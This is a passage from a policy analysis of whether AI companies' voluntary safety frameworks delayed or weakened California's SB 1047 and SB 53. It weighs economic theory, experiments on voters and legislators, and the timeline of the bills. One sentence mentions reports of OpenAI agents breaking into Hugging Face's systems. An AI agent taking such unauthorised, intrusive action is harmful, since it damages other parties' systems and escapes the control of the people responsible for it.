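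The residents in this example are better off, because they have $21 million of cleaner air and have spent nothing, whereas the campaign would have left them with $20 million. In standard economic models of competition, an established company deters a newcomer by making entry less rewarding, but here the companies deter the public from campaigning by making it better off. Preemption can therefore be good for everyone, provided that the voluntary cuts are real. If the residents believed the cuts were worth $21 million when they were really worth $5 million, they would have given up a good law for very little.

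Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. A greater threat led companies to release less. This supports half of the theory, that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not establish that their restraint then stopped a law from passing.

A later theoretical article, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, argues that the possibility of companies regulating themselves saves the government administrative costs but also leads to delays. Delay matters more for a fast-moving technology than for most others, because the products may have changed completely by the time a law is in place.

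This theory does not fit SB 1047 well. Its central mechanism is discouraging people from starting a campaign, but the bill's sponsors had started one and won in both houses of the legislature. If the frameworks did stop the bill, they did so at the last stage, by influencing the governor's decision on whether to sign it.

Researchers can measure how much of a chemical a factory releases, but they have no equivalent measure for a safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. In 2024, the public could not easily tell whether the frameworks were closer to the $21 million cut or the $5 million one.

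### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

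That last result matters here because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had still not published frameworks in September 2024. If people respond to AI companies as they did to polluters, the frameworks should have been a fairly weak argument against SB 1047. The White House voluntary commitments had more signatories but less in common with the bill.

An official might lose interest in a problem that companies are already dealing with, possibly because the official would get less of the credit for solving it. Druckman and Valdes (2018), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, examined this in a survey of state legislators in the summer of 2016. They wrote to 7,338 addresses, and 663 people replied, about a quarter of whom did not identify themselves as the legislator. Each respondent read an email from a fictional constituent who wanted a minimum wage of $15 an hour. In one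 version, the constituent mentioned a campaign to lobby legislators. In another, the constituent said the campaign was urging boycotts of companies because that would achieve more. A third version mentioned neither tactic.

A typical respondent who read about lobbying had an 89 percent probability of expecting voters to give the legislature a fair amount or a lot of the credit for a higher wage, compared with 73 percent for one who read about boycotts.

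The effect on willingness to sponsor a bill was much smaller. The probability of being somewhat or very likely to sponsor one was 20 percent after the email about lobbying and 15 percent after the one about boycotts, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Both emails made respondents more willing to sponsor a bill than the email that mentioned neither tactic. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators who expect companies to change anyway may want to pass a law to control the details.

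The drop in willingness to act was concentrated among Republicans, so the experiment gives little reason to think a Democratic governor would respond the same way. It also concerned activist pressure on companies, not companies' pledges to the government. And Druckman and Valdes left out California and New York, which had already passed higher minimum wages.

This research makes preemption plausible enough to investigate, but showing that it happened requires evidence about SB 1047 itself. The experiments were in other fields and measured what people said they would support when they had little at stake. Newsom had to decide on a finished bill, with lobbyists on both sides and his national reputation to consider.

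### Did companies adopt the measures because of the bill?

Mostly they could not have, because the most important measures came first.

| Date | Voluntary measure | Stage of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House voluntary commitments | No bill |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Wiener publishes his outline, SB 294 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | SB 1047 still two months from introduction |
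| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | Senate passes SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let AISI test their models | Legislature gives final approval |
| By February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish their first frameworks | Newsom has vetoed SB 1047 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared in the same month as Wiener's outline, SB 294, but Anthropic's senior staff had spent months drafting the policy, so they had almost certainly begun before they could have read the outline. If anything, the policy influenced the outline, which would have required companies to "practice responsible scaling".

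There is more reason to suspect that the voluntary measures from 2024 were meant to preempt the bill. The testing agreements with AISI became public on the day of the final Senate vote, and two trade associations cited them to Newsom the next day. But one of the two companies that signed them was Anthropic, which had told Newsom a week earlier that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill is also unlikely to have motivated the Seoul commitments, which companies "from across the world" made at a summit organised by the British and South Korean governments.

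Companies may still have been responding to the threat of regulation in general. When the White House announced the first commitments, it also promised an executive order and said it would pursue legislation. Under the theory of Maxwell and colleagues, one would expect companies to offer voluntary commitments at such a time.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that voluntary agreements sponsored by governments may be weak tools used when political opposition has already ruled out stronger ones, rather than a cheap way to head off regulation, as other economists had treated them. This seems to explain the White House commitments at least as well. President Biden could invite seven companies to make promises, but he could not make Congress pass a law. If Lyon's explanation applies here, the lack of a federal law led to the commitments,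 not the reverse.

However, the timing is evidence about motive, and preemption depends on effect. A framework from 2023 could still have helped to defeat a bill from 2024.

### Did the argument reach anyone who could stop the bill?

Both Wiener and the bill's opponents cited the voluntary commitments. CalMatters (2024) described the bill much as Wiener did, as an attempt to codify and enforce testing that companies had already agreed to. Legislators could therefore treat the commitments as a reason to vote for the bill or against it.

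Most legislators voted for SB 1047, and no one voted against it in its first four committee votes, according to the bill history in LegiPlex. The number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine in August. By then, the Chamber's coalition had begun to cite the White House commitments as a reason to leave the matter to the federal government. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and several members of Congress had also come out against the bill over the same months, mostly on other grounds, so the eight additional no votes are poor evidence that any one argument persuaded senators.

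Newsom mentioned neither the companies' frameworks nor the White House commitments in his veto message. Such an omission is usually weak evidence of a politician's reasoning, but it deserves a little more weight here. According to CalMatters, California governors typically justify a veto by calling the bill bad policy, too expensive or redundant. If Newsom had believed that companies were already doing what SB 1047 required, he could have called the bill redundant. He instead objected that it covered the wrong models, and in the same message he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

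The commitments might still have influenced Newsom even though he did not cite them among his reasons. If he had thought that nobody was testing these models for catastrophic risks, he would have found a veto harder to defend, both to himself and to the public. The frameworks may therefore have made the veto feel safe, though no public document confirms this or rules it out.

### Would SB 1047 otherwise have become law?

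SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law. Newsom vetoed about 18 percent of the nearly 1,000 bills that the legislature passed in the final days of the 2024 session, according to CalMatters. Based on that rate alone, SB 1047 had roughly a four in five chance of becoming law.

CalMatters says governors also block bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. Anyone following SB 1047 knew that both were true of it, so its chances of being signed were surely worse than four in five, though nobody can say by how much.

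The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) puts the Senate requirement at 27 votes, and SB 1047 had received 30. The 80-member Assembly would have needed 54 votes, and the bill had received 48 there. Six more may have been within reach, since 16 members had not voted. But overrides are rare in California, and legislators who support a bill will not necessarily defy a governor of their own party over it.

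It is hard to judge what would have happened without the voluntary frameworks, because both sides relied on them. The trade associations would have lacked one of their arguments, but Wiener would have lacked the model for his bill and his best reply to the claim that it was unworkable. Anthropic could not have told legislators from experience that the burden was reasonable. California might have passed a stricter bill in 2024, or there might have been no bill of this kind for Newsom to veto.

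### Did the frameworks make the law weaker?

The preemption argument is more promising for what followed the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the 2025 law a "pared-down successor" to SB 1047. The frameworks may have influenced that law even if they did not cause the veto.

In the findings of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature states its intent to create more transparency and observes that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty, whereas in SB 53 the legislature hopes for due care. This is close to what one would expect if legislators had come to rely on voluntary caution for the part of the problem they were no longer regulating.

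SB 53's overlap with existing practice supports the same conclusion. Brookings judges that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, and that it therefore does more to hold companies to the same standards than to create new duties.

On the other hand, parts of SB 53 go beyond the companies' commitments. The companies had not promised to report dangerous incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or given their employees a legal right to take concerns to the Attorney General. If the frameworks had limited what the law could require, legislators should have dropped these duties along with the audits.

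Other causes can explain why the law was mild. Newsom had just vetoed a stronger bill, and Wiener needed his signature. The governor's expert group had recommended disclosure, and opponents were still asking for cuts. An author in Wiener's position would have written a weaker bill in 2025 even if no company had published a framework.

The clearest documented case of weakening happened before the veto. In July 2024, Anthropic cited ambiguities it had found in its own policy as a reason officials should not judge the contents of any company's plan. Within a month, according to Tech Policy Press, the Assembly had advanced the bill with weaker enforcement "after industry engagement". The frameworks were part of the argument for those changes presented to the committee that made them, and Wiener said he had accepted some of the company's proposals. But Anthropic offered its experience as evidence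 about what kind of law would work, and did not argue that its framework made a law unnecessary. Whether this counts as preemption depends on how broadly one reads "weaken".

### The case for preemption

According to the preemption account, voluntary frameworks delayed binding law in California by a year and made it narrower. The best evidence for this is that opponents cited the frameworks when they wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, that he then vetoed SB 1047, and that the law he eventually signed let companies decide how careful to be.

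The weakest point in the claim that voluntary frameworks preempted binding law is the lack of direct evidence that the argument for them influenced Newsom's decision. The order of events also fits the claim poorly. Only a handful of companies had published frameworks when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By March 2025 twelve had, including most of the leading developers, and six months later he signed SB 53. If self-regulation reduces the demand for law, California should have become less likely to legislate over that year. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 as well as later. That supports the idea that frameworks narrowed the law more strongly than the idea that they delayed it.

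Newsom's files could settle the question. Briefings from his staff and state agencies, notes of his calls and earlier drafts of the veto message would show whether anyone advised him that the companies had the problem under control. The companies' lobbying plans would help show whether they saw the frameworks as a way to avoid a law, but not whether the frameworks had that effect.

### The case for a template

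Another account is that the frameworks made legislation possible. Wiener took the idea of responsible scaling from industry practice in 2023, and SB 1047's safety and security protocols closely resembled the companies' own documents. The legislature cited those documents in SB 53's findings as grounds for making reporting mandatory.

The idea then spread to New York, whose RAISE Act has nearly the same text as SB 53 but some stricter provisions, including penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. European regulators have also built on safety frameworks. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Officials on two continents probably could not have written such rules so quickly if no company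 had produced a framework first.

This account does not easily explain the veto, however. SB 1047 drew on the same template, so the template was not enough to get a bill signed. The account also risks crediting the frameworks for a law that might have been stronger without them. Legislators might otherwise have looked to the safety rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, which regulators did not simply copy from the companies' own plans.

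Illinois legislators had the same company frameworks available in 2026 and still required independent audits, which California had dropped. This is some evidence that legislators can draw on voluntary frameworks and still require more than the frameworks do. The drafting files in Wiener's office would show how much of each bill came from the frameworks, and whether the audit requirement was removed in September 2025 because companies did not already do such audits or simply because opponents objected.

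### The case that the frameworks were irrelevant to the veto

The simplest explanation is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons that did not depend on voluntary safety frameworks, such as his fear of a chilling effect on the industry, his written objections to the bill's threshold, and political pressure.

This account explains the veto better than the other two because it relies only on motives that Newsom came close to stating himself. But it explains little else. If the frameworks had been irrelevant throughout, SB 53 would not consist so largely of a duty to publish and follow one. It also leaves open the possibility that the frameworks reassured Newsom in the background. The same briefings and drafts would test this. If they covered jobs, tax revenue and open-source software at length and never mentioned the companies' commitments, the preemption account of the veto would have very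 little support.

On the public evidence, the accounts fit different stages of the legislation's history. Economic and political worries most likely caused the veto, and so the delay. The frameworks did much to make SB 53 possible and to shape it. Along with the veto and continued industry opposition, they probably also helped limit what it requires. That last effect could reasonably be called a mild form of preemption, but the frameworks were not mostly responsible for what SB 53 leaves out.

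### How legislators now guard against substitution

By 2025 California's legislators treated voluntary measures as a possible substitute for law and drafted legislation to prevent that substitution. They described the shortcomings of voluntary reporting in SB 53's findings and rejected most of OpenAI's request to count other agreements as compliance.

In 2026, Wiener and four legislators from New York and Illinois asked companies for a new voluntary agreement. Many people in the industry had begun to call for a slowdown the preceding summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But no company felt able to slow down alone.

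On 3 September, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They wanted the companies to coordinate the pace of development until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Wiener's office connected the appeal to new reports about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and to the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

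The proposal addresses two known weaknesses of the 2023 and 2024 commitments. The companies would negotiate it jointly, so each would have some assurance that its rivals were bound by the same terms. Third parties could also verify compliance, whereas the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments it obtained.

Bores and colleagues added that they did not view the pact "as a replacement for robust actions at the state, federal, and/or international levels." They turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Wiener, who had argued since 2023 that voluntary promises were not enough, now thought a promise might be the only measure fast enough to help.

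The disclaimer is useful because anyone who cites the pact against a future bill will have to explain why its proposers disagreed. But the legislators also wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". An opponent of regulation could quote that sentence without the disclaimer and ask what a state law would add if only companies can prevent a catastrophe.

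In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when every company in the industry took part. This is another reason for caution, because Bores and colleagues are asking for full participation. A pact that all the leading developers had signed and outsiders had checked would protect the public far better than the promises of 2023. But it would also be a much more persuasive argument against legislation, especially in Congress, which the five legislators do not control and which could preempt the laws they wrote.
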